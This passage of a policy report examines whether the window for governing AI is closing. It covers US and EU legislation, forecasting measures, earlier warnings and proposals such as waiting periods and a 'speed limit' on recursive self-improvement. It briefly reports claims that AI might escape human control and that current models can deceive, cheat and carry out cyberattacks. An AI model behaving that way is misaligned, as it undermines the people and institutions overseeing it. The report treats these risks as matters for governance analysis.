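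The second possibility matters because foresight may be improving quickly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it has improved. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons. It did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them, so a law written then could easily have missed the worst of them. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here" and wanted binding rules.

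Suppose, with invented figures, that lawmakers' chance of picking the better of two rules rose from 55% in 2023 to 75% in 2026, raising their foresight from 0.1 to 0.5. Steerability would then be higher in 2026 unless malleability had fallen by more than 80%.

### First test: score the five signs now and again later

Earlier technologies suggest judging how open the window for steering AI is by whether workable alternatives still exist, how fast people are committing to the technology compared with how long its effects take to show, how many decision-makers there are, how hard it would be to reverse course, and how strong the organised groups that benefit are. Scoring AI on these signs once gives a rough idea of how open the window is, but a second score years later is needed to show whether it was closing.

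AI has more competing developers than competing designs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories (those building the most capable models). Nearly all of them train large neural networks of the same general type on similar data. Customers who dislike one company can switch to another, but they have few options if they want a fundamentally different kind of AI.

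Those companies are also most of the decision-makers. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a small number of private firms decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Governments still have power over the firms and over the markets and infrastructure the firms need.

The speed of commitment is harder to judge because some lessons take longer to learn than others. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and was soon briefing officials on a stronger model, Astra, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. A version of Astra was public by mid-November, about four months after GPT-5.6. In June, President Trump signed an order that encourages companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before releasing it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)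 reports that an earlier outline suggested 90 days.

If five laboratories each released a model every four months, the government would have 15 to test each year. It would be testing an average of 1.2 models at a time if each test took 30 days, and 3.7 if each took 90. That seems manageable, though the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

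Testers can look for dangerous abilities in 30 days, but a model's effects on schools and jobs take years to appear. Companies are not waiting for those results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that leading firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. This spending resembles the reactor orders of the 1960s, except that the firms can at least try current models before ordering the computers for later ones.

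How hard it is to reverse course depends on what people would have to give up. Amodei says that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. A November 2025 essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a study suggesting that 84% of American teachers used AI tools in some way. In another study, only 18% of school districts had given formal guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year. Such users can usually replace one model with another easily, but many of them would already find it hard to do without AI altogether.

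AI's beneficiaries are organised and strong. Rugaber and colleagues note that spending on data centres has lifted the stock market and therefore the investment accounts of higher-income Americans, so the beneficiaries include many people who have never worked for an AI company. But data centres have also provoked local opposition from both parties, and the industry is divided, since at least one leading company wants binding rules.

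#### What companies can replace and what nobody can recall

A company can replace a model within months and, if it runs the model on its own computers, withdraw it in a day. But it cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers set during training, once other people have copied them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it for another purpose. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

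A developer therefore loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, but it can still keep next year's weights private. Old weights also matter less as better models appear, unless the old model was already capable of serious harm. Permanence has benefits too, because no company or government can take a published model away from people who depend on it.

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* argues that rules should depend on measured risk and favour neither open nor closed models. It accepts that open weights may carry special risks because anyone can retrain them. For open weights, such a rule would work only if it applied before publication, whereas a regulator could correct a mistake about a closed model after its release.

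### The state of AI law in December 2026

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

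California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are transparency laws, which Amodei says Anthropic supported. Such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers have better evidence when they write stricter rules.

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. The June order ruled out any requirement for a licence or advance approval. Even so, Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes it as a drastic change of position for the administration. On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

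The accord had no dates until December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

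| Bill | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Congress can draft a bill faster than its reputation suggests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that the original FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to its introduction in July. The draft included a three-year ban on certain state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

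The European Union acted earlier and then postponed part of its law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with rules for "high-risk" systems due to apply from 2 August 2026. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*). The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Other parts of the Act still applied from 2 August, including full enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office, according to the legal-technology publication ComplexDiscovery.

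The delay shows that a government can pass a law early and correct it later, as Collingridge and Parson recommended. This flexibility also has a drawback, since people who wanted protection from high-risk systems in 2026 will wait at least 16 months longer for it.

International rules are even weaker. Chesterman describes them as overwhelmingly non-binding and cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that a hundred countries had joined none of the seven most important initiatives. He argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, though he acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came about quickly.

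#### Scoring AI

The table uses the same scale as for the earlier technologies, so a high score suggests an open window.

| Feature of AI | Alternatives | Speed | Deciders | Reversal | Beneficiaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for testing new models | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 3 |
| Size and location of data centres | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
| Whether a developer publishes its next model's weights | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4 |
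| Weights already published | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Testing rules score 1 for alternatives because Congress has several bills to choose from, and 1 for reversal because companies could add outside tests without giving up their models. The biggest difference is between a model's weights before and after publication, when their total score falls from 4 to ½ in a day.

Someone else could reasonably change several of these scores by half a point, and the totals for earlier technologies were poor predictors, so the table can't be used to predict whether Congress will succeed.

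The 2026 scores give later researchers something to compare with. They could score the same features in 2031 and 2036 without seeing the 2026 scores, and record every serious attempt to change the rules. If testing rules still scored 3 or more, and attempts to change them succeeded as often and did as much good as in 2026, that would count against the claim that Congress had a better chance in 2026. If the score fell but attempts kept succeeding, the features would be poor signs of when rules are easy to change.

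### Second test: measure how quickly the possible outcomes narrow

As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term, lock-in narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes. Forecasters could look for a smaller version of this over ten years by agreeing on a list of outcomes for 2036, giving each a probability, and repeating the exercise every year.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If the outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

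H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Suppose the question is who will control the most capable AI in 2036, and the possible answers are a few companies, a few governments, many small developers, or nobody because governments have banned it. If forecasters give each answer 25%, their uncertainty is 2 bits. Then something happens that raises the first answer to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each:

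H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36

The uncertainty has fallen by 0.64 bits, and three of the four outcomes have become much less likely. This is a sign of hardening, unless the forecasters have only discovered something that was settled all along.

Evidence that an event changed the outcome does not show that anyone could have steered it. The event might have been a discovery that the best models need a hundred times more computing power than people had thought. That would favour a few rich companies, but no legislature could have changed the requirement. Even if somebody did choose the event, they may have had no idea which choice was better.

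Some fall is also normal, because a good forecaster's uncertainty about 2036 shrinks on average as 2036 approaches, just as weather forecasts for Saturday improve during the week. A fall from 2 bits to zero over ten years averages 0.2 bits a year. A lasting drop of 0.64 bits in one year, more than three times that average, would be evidence that the year was unusual.

To learn whether somebody could steer the outcome, researchers would need to ask for two forecasts, one in case Congress passes a particular law and one in case it does not. Suppose the law has a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, forecasters give many small developers a 70% chance of controlling the best AI and each of the three other outcomes 10%. If it fails, they give a few companies the 70% chance and each of the other outcomes 10%. Before the vote, the probabilities average 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, an uncertainty of 1.72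 bits. Afterwards the uncertainty is 1.36 bits whichever way Congress votes, so the vote removes about 0.37 bits. If the two forecasts were identical, the vote would remove no uncertainty, however much the outcomes narrowed later.

Paired forecasts measure malleability better than a fall in uncertainty does, but they may not isolate the law's effect. If Congress passes the law, large companies are probably already losing influence there, and the forecast may partly reflect that loss. To separate the two, forecasters would have to imagine that an accident decided the vote, such as one member missing a flight. They would still need to judge separately which outcome is better.

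If the two forecasts in each pair differed as much for a similar vote in 2031 as for a vote in 2026, that would count against the claim that AI is easier to steer now, provided that lawmakers' foresight had not got worse.

Forecasts about AI may be too erratic for small changes to mean much. Robert Wiblin, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that view two months later. Wiblin also recorded a video explaining why many experts now expected artificial general intelligence later than they had a year before, but by the time it came out, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates. Someone measuring uncertainty during such a swing might mistake a temporary change of opinion for hardening.

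### Third test: check whether earlier windows closed

People have said for several years that the window for steering AI is closing, so some of their claims are old enough to check. Such a claim usually predicts that a danger will arrive or grow by a certain time, and that action will be harder or less useful afterwards. The first prediction is much easier to check, but only the second is about a window.

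#### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published a letter in March 2023 calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's opening, reproduced in Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), says that the laboratories were locked in a race and that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the necessary care. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have stopped AI research in general or affected systems already on the market.

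The race continued without a pause, as the letter implied it would. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but Google announced the next month that it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a rival company in July. The letter had called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop, but no government did.

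The letter did not say when it would be too late. The best available test is what happened to its other requests, most of which were for better governance.

| Request in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | The EU has its AI Office; three US bills would create a regulator |
| Outside auditing | Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Ways to recognise AI-generated content | An EU deadline for providers fell on 2 December |
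| Liability for harm that AI causes | The draft SAFE AI Act includes it |

The window for these measures did not close in 2023, because they are still making progress more than three years later. That progress is partial, and the delay may have done harm that no later law can undo. A pause is probably harder now, because it would leave hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of new equipment underused. The letter's warning therefore seems more accurate for the pause than for the other measures.

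#### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, or by about April 2026, because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". It also recalled a warning from about a year earlier that the most capable models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. That period ran from roughly the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

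The warning about cyberattacks came true on time. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and Amodei wrote in a June essay that it had shown the risks to be "very real". The company was forecasting the abilities of products it was building, so it had better information than most forecasters but also an interest in making those products sound powerful. The warning about weapons is less clearly right. Amodei wrote in the same essay only that biological risks "may soon follow". The original warning was that models "might" pose these risks, so strictly speaking no outcome could have proved it wrong.

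Governments mostly missed Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline. Three American states passed transparency laws, which covered part of what Anthropic had asked for, but Congress passed nothing. Interest in acting revived around the time the deadline passed, and action did not become harder. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the American debate after the Mythos announcement, especially among officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI.

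Anthropic could reply that it meant *proactive* prevention, before the danger arrived. On that reading, the window for cyber risks did close in April 2026, because lawmakers can no longer act before models have these abilities. But this is true by definition of any risk that has materialised, and it does not show that acting earlier would have worked better. Amodei's own account of how little people understood in 2023 and 2024 gives reason to doubt that detailed rules written then would have worked better.

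Anthropic also predicted that delay might lead to badly designed, knee-jerk regulation. So far the federal response has been cautious, with a voluntary 30-day period replacing the longer one in the first draft. Nobody can properly judge this prediction until Congress passes a law.

#### A window that opened twice

Political interest in AI rules has risen, fallen and risen again. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models and governments met for an AI safety summit. The American government later turned against state regulation, and international meetings moved on to investment and adoption. Chesterman adds that by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and that many attendees thought that year's summit resembled a trade show. Political interest rose again after Mythos appeared.

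This is evidence against a single window that closes steadily as AI gets older. For legislation, at least, malleability seems to depend heavily on events. It's weaker evidence against the need to act soon, since another opportunity may not follow this one, and the next event may do more harm than the announcement of a model.

Two well-known statements are too few to establish how often such claims are right, and people tend to remember the dramatic ones. Many others can't be judged right or wrong. Chesterman quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas as writing in 2025 that "we may not have many future chances" to get AI governance right, which is compatible with almost anything that could happen next. Claims that it is too early to regulate should be tested too, because they imply that waiting will produce better laws, and people who make them rarely say when the wait should end.

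Future claims would be much more useful if they included a date and a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Congress will not pass a testing law after 2027. If Congress passes one in 2029, they score 0.81, while someone who was 60% sure scores 0.36. A group that announced the last chance every year would soon have a visibly poor record.

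### What a fast or a slow course would look like

AI advanced very quickly in 2026. Astra solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and Axios reports that parts of the process by which AI could improve itself are starting to appear. Altman and Musk both say the singularity has begun, but they have a commercial interest in people believing this, and humans still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. Even so, little in the year's results suggests that progress was slowing.

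Those who expect slower progress rely mainly on evidence of how models handle complicated real-world work. Speaking in early July, Wiblin found the evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first appeared, because models still struggled with such work. Researchers had tried to measure this gap by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. Astra's mathematical results came later, but mathematics is an unusually tidy subject in which a computer can check an answer, so they are little evidence of how well models can run a business.

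The R Street Institute's essay compares two fictional Americans. One, born in 1865, grows up with mule-drawn ploughs and dies in 1945 in a world of electric light, aeroplanes and atomic bombs. The other, born in 1945, sees plenty of change by 2025 but lives her whole life with cars, big corporations and public high schools. According to the essay, the signs are inconclusive on whether AI will bring changes like those in the first life or the second. If they are like those in the second, existing institutions and limited regulation may be enough. The essay appeared before most of 2026's AI progress, but its argument is about daily life, which has changed much less than the models have.

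The two views lead to different predictions about steering. On the slow course, schools and hospitals will still be deciding how to use AI in 2031, and their decisions will have become only gradually harder to reverse. On the fast course, reversal should become much harder within a few years, as organisations hand work over to AI and their own staff no longer know how to do it. Researchers could track this by asking organisations each year how long they would need to go back to working without AI.

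Amodei expects AI equivalent to a country of geniuses in a data centre if existing trends continue for only "a year or two longer", which means by about June 2028. If companies keep adding computing power and no such AI exists by then, that will count against the fast view.

If the AI Amodei predicts arrived on time, the timetable of any law would matter, though this would not prove that 2026 was the best moment to pass one. Hashim and colleagues think delay is the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, a month after Amodei's date. The government's emergency power to halt a model, however, would begin almost immediately.

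## How should effort be spread over time?

Suppose a campaign group can make only one serious attempt to change a technology. If it acts now, it has a 60% chance of backing the better of two options. If it studies the technology for five years first, the chance rises to 80%, but with probability *q* it will then be too late and the attempt will achieve nothing. MacAskill uses the same two percentages to illustrate the value of information, but doesn't include the risk of being too late.

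If backing the better option is worth 1, the case for waiting depends on how much harm the worse one does:

| Value of a wrong choice | Acting now | Acting later, if still possible | Waiting is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 25% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 67% |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

In the first row, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.6 only if *q* is below 25%. In the second row, acting now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and acting later is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so waiting can be better even if the window will probably close.

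The threshold moves because five years of study raises the chance of being right by a third and halves the chance of being wrong. The second benefit matters only if mistakes do harm.

The threshold also depends on what happens if nobody acts. In the first row, missing the window is as bad as choosing wrongly, since both are worth 0. In the second row, missing it loses only half as much as choosing wrongly, compared with the best outcome. If the worse option would win by default, missing the window would also be worth −1, and the threshold would drop back to 25%. Two people can therefore agree about how fast a window is closing and still disagree about whether to act, because only one of them thinks the default is tolerable.

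### Keeping a choice open

In 1974, economists worked out a general case for waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve an ancient redwood forest or log it. People can log a preserved forest later, but they cannot restore one that they have cut down. Their paper and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, written independently, both show that decision-makers who compare only average costs and benefits will make irreversible choices too readily, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting.

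Suppose, with invented figures, that logging the forest is worth 10. The standing forest will turn out to be worth 0 or 18, with equal probability, so its average value is 9 and logging looks slightly better. But if the owner waits until the forest's value is known, they will log it half the time, for 10, and keep it half the time, for 18. That averages 14, so keeping the choice open has an option value of 4. Waiting is worthwhile unless the owner loses more than 4 from the delay.

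This argument holds only if the owner learns something and only one of the choices is irreversible. With technologies the second condition often fails, because doing nothing can also be hard to undo. For example, leaving third-party cookies alone in 1997 let a large industry grow up around them. Robert Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that firms cannot recover what they spend on complying with a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, and that society may be unable to remove the pollution that builds up while regulators wait. Wanting to keep options open could therefore justify either acting or waiting, depending on which loss is larger.

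### Patient money

The most extreme argument for waiting is financial. MacAskill points out that resources invested for 200 years at a real return of 5% a year would grow 17,000-fold.

He builds on a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good a donor does in a given year depends on how much they spend, how quickly extra spending becomes less effective, and how good that year's opportunities are. Most people would rather have things sooner, so savers earn a return for waiting. A donor who cares equally about every generation earns the same return but doesn't mind the wait.

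The 17,000-fold figure makes waiting look better than it is, because the rest of the economy grows too. Influence may depend on a donor's share of the world's resources, and by another of MacAskill's figures, that share rises only sevenfold in 200 years when the return on investment is one percentage point above economic growth. In that case, spending now would be better if the present were more than seven times as influential as 2226. Governments also sometimes seize funds, and trustees sometimes change a fund's aims. With a 1% chance of such a loss each year, a fund has a 13% chance of lasting 200 years, which is low enough to cancel the sevenfold gain on average.

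In a simple version of the model, the best rate of spending depends heavily on the donor's view of the window. Suppose each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good. The best share of the fund to spend each year is then the annual risk of losing the fund plus the rate at which opportunities are getting worse, whatever the return on investment. If the risk is 0.5% and opportunities aren't getting worse, the donor should spend 0.5% a year. If the risk is the same but opportunities lose half their value every ten years, the best share is about 7.4%.

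Opportunities may also improve over time. In one of MacAskill's examples, a donor's best option today is worth 1, while a later donor has a 50% chance of an option worth 2 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.5. The later donor's option is worth 1.25 on average, so it is better to wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average falls to 0.65 and it is better to give now.

### Work that has to start early

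Researchers cannot save their working time for later use. Toby Ord's *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) asks when people should work on dangers that could end civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. The main reason to wait is that people understand distant dangers poorly and may solve the wrong problem.

But Ord also gave several reasons for starting early. A small field is easier to redirect than a large one. People who train themselves or recruit others early have more capacity when the danger gets close. And some work has to be done in order. If a safety method takes eight three-month experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before, it will take two years no matter how many people join in the last six months.

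In 2014, Ord advised putting more effort into recruitment, training and choosing directions over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks after that. That decade has passed, so on his timetable more effort should now go into research on specific risks. The case for this would be even stronger for anyone who now expects advanced AI sooner than they did in 2014.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022) modeled similar considerations numerically in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, funders spend money on research and influence, which accumulate until AGI arrives. The amount accumulated by then determines the chance that AGI goes well. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought the actual rate was at most 3%.

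The results depend heavily on when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, and they are now dated. A funder who spent 35% a year would still have 42% of its capital after two years, before investment returns. If AGI arrived then, much of that money would be too late to serve its purpose, unless the period afterwards also offered good opportunities to spend it. Someone who agrees with Amodei that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could exist by mid-2028 has reason to spend faster than any of these rates.

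### When to regulate a technology whose harms are uncertain

Economic models give different answers to this question mainly because they are built on different assumptions about how society learns. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) consider a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. Society gradually learns whether the danger is real, and industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it. The best course is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows. Firms left to themselves adopt it too quickly, because part of the damage would fall on other people.

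They find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage from a disaster would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, because faster improvement means a disaster would destroy more.

Joshua Gans (2025) shows in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that faster adoption can be better than delay if society learns about harms by using the technology, because slower adoption then means slower learning. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 100 users has about a 10% chance of producing at least one case, while a trial with 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Faster adoption would therefore reveal the problem sooner, and it is easier to justify if people can stop using the chatbot once they discover the harm.

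Each model suits different risks. Gans's argument is persuasive for harms that are common, visible and limited, such as bad medical advice or cheating in schools, but much less so for a harm that happens once and cannot be repaired, because society would have to suffer the harm to learn about it. Tests in a closed environment are meant to teach the same lessons without the damage, but they work only as well as they resemble real use.

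Other models compare types of rule. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that compulsory testing is not enough by itself, but that cheap tests combined with liability for harm come close to the best result. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who does not know how a company learns about its own technology. The rule with the best worst-case outcome can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard limit on how much the company may experiment. The limit resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out a product under restrictions. A legislature cannot use any of these models to choose which year to act in, since nobody has measured the quantities they require.

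### Choices that expire

Collingridge's remedies were meant to keep technologies changeable for longer, which would extend the window that this report has so far treated as fixed. Laws can have some of the same flexibility.

Suppose the campaign group can choose now and revise its choice in five years, a wrong choice is worth 0, and revising subtracts 0.05 from the value. If the window stays open, the group gets 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the window closes, it keeps its first choice, worth 0.6. When *q* is 25%, the average is 0.71, compared with 0.60 for either waiting or choosing permanently now.

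But the result is much closer if a wrong choice is worth −1. The revisable choice is then worth 0.46 and waiting is worth 0.45, so a little harm during the five years would make waiting better. Temporary measures are most attractive when a mistaken one does little damage before anybody corrects it, as with a testing requirement that turns out to be unnecessary. They are less attractive for a measure such as a ban on a useful medicine.

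An expiry date makes a law easier to drop, because its supporters have to win another vote. In 1994, for example, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress failed to renew it. Sixteen of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were also due to expire, at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and then made fourteen of them permanent. The expiry date didn't guarantee a careful look at the evidence in either case. But it reliably determines which side benefits from a deadlock, so campaigners should consider which side they want to have that advantage.

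Legislators can also write a rule that takes effect only when specified evidence appears, such as a test showing that a model can help make biological weapons. They can agree on the rule before they know which company will reach the threshold first, and it imposes little burden if the danger never comes. But somebody must judge whether the evidence has appeared, often while a company with billions of dollars at stake insists that it has not.

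A fixed delay needs less judgement. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The number might start at 10 and rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find. An auditor could end a model's delay early in an emergency. The rule is easy to check, but it would delay safe models as long as dangerous ones, and someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough to be covered.

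### Buying time for AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities might improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing such progress. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories were asking for preparation, not for a slower pace now.

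This is a request to keep open the option of slowing down later. It makes sense even for someone who doubts that a slowdown will be necessary, because the tools take time to build. If reliable ways of checking compliance take 18 months to develop and people recognise the need for them only six months ahead, a government that has not prepared will be a year late. But the option is worth nothing unless somebody is willing to use it when the time comes.

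Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and called for slower progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes researchers would learn more from extra time now and could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if they had another year or two.

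In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

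#### Too short?

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait before using a new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

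The two estimates come from the same family of models, built by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Both describe a period of self-improvement that nobody has observed. But they suggest that the proposal falls well short of its purpose. If a 60-day wait causes 126 days of delay, even a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months, and probably longer, since the 14-day wait adds more delay per day of waiting than the 60-day one.

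Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step but wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how close the danger is, and he and Amodei disagree about that.

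#### Unnecessary or harmful?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, has attacked the campaign from the other side. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. He has since called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect the companies it is supposed to restrain (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

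Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down alone, but the company chose 14 days for itself after its chief executive had recommended 60 to 90 for everyone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers have urged the laboratories to agree on a pace among themselves, but Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

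The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for audits and risk assessments, which would be harder for a small company to afford. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly burden the leaders and give their rivals a chance to catch up.

Many American politicians see China as the rival that matters. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in Chinese state media, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its competitive edge. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the American advantage consists mainly of having about nine times as much computing power, which a modest slowdown would not remove. This seems a good answer to objections to a 90-day wait, but it is weaker for a slowdown of many years, during which China could build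 more data centres or export controls could fail. Qi also quotes Chinese experts who believe that both American camps want to contain China. If officials in Beijing share that belief, an international deal would face some of the same distrust that defeated the Baruch Plan.

A pause could also mean that humanity never gets superintelligence or its benefits. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investors' confidence, that a pause would probably destroy it, and that restarting would be difficult. The American nuclear industry, which has built very few reactors since its boom ended, lends the worry some support. But AI has many more commercial uses than a reactor does, and companies could keep selling existing models during a pause.

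The weight to give delayed benefits depends partly on values. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of causes that superintelligence might cure. He finds that they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe, and that the best plan is frequently to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who also counts future generations would see extinction as a much greater loss and should be willing to wait longer.

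### Dividing the effort

The campaign group had to put everything into one attempt. Most groups can divide their effort, and usually they should, because the first million dollars tends to achieve more than the tenth. Suppose that quadrupling the effort at either date only doubles its effect. The best division is then in proportion to the square of what effort is worth at each date. With the 60% and 80% from the two-date example, this gives:

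| Chance that the window closes first (*q*) | Share to spend now if a wrong choice is worth 0 | Share to spend now if it is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 12% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
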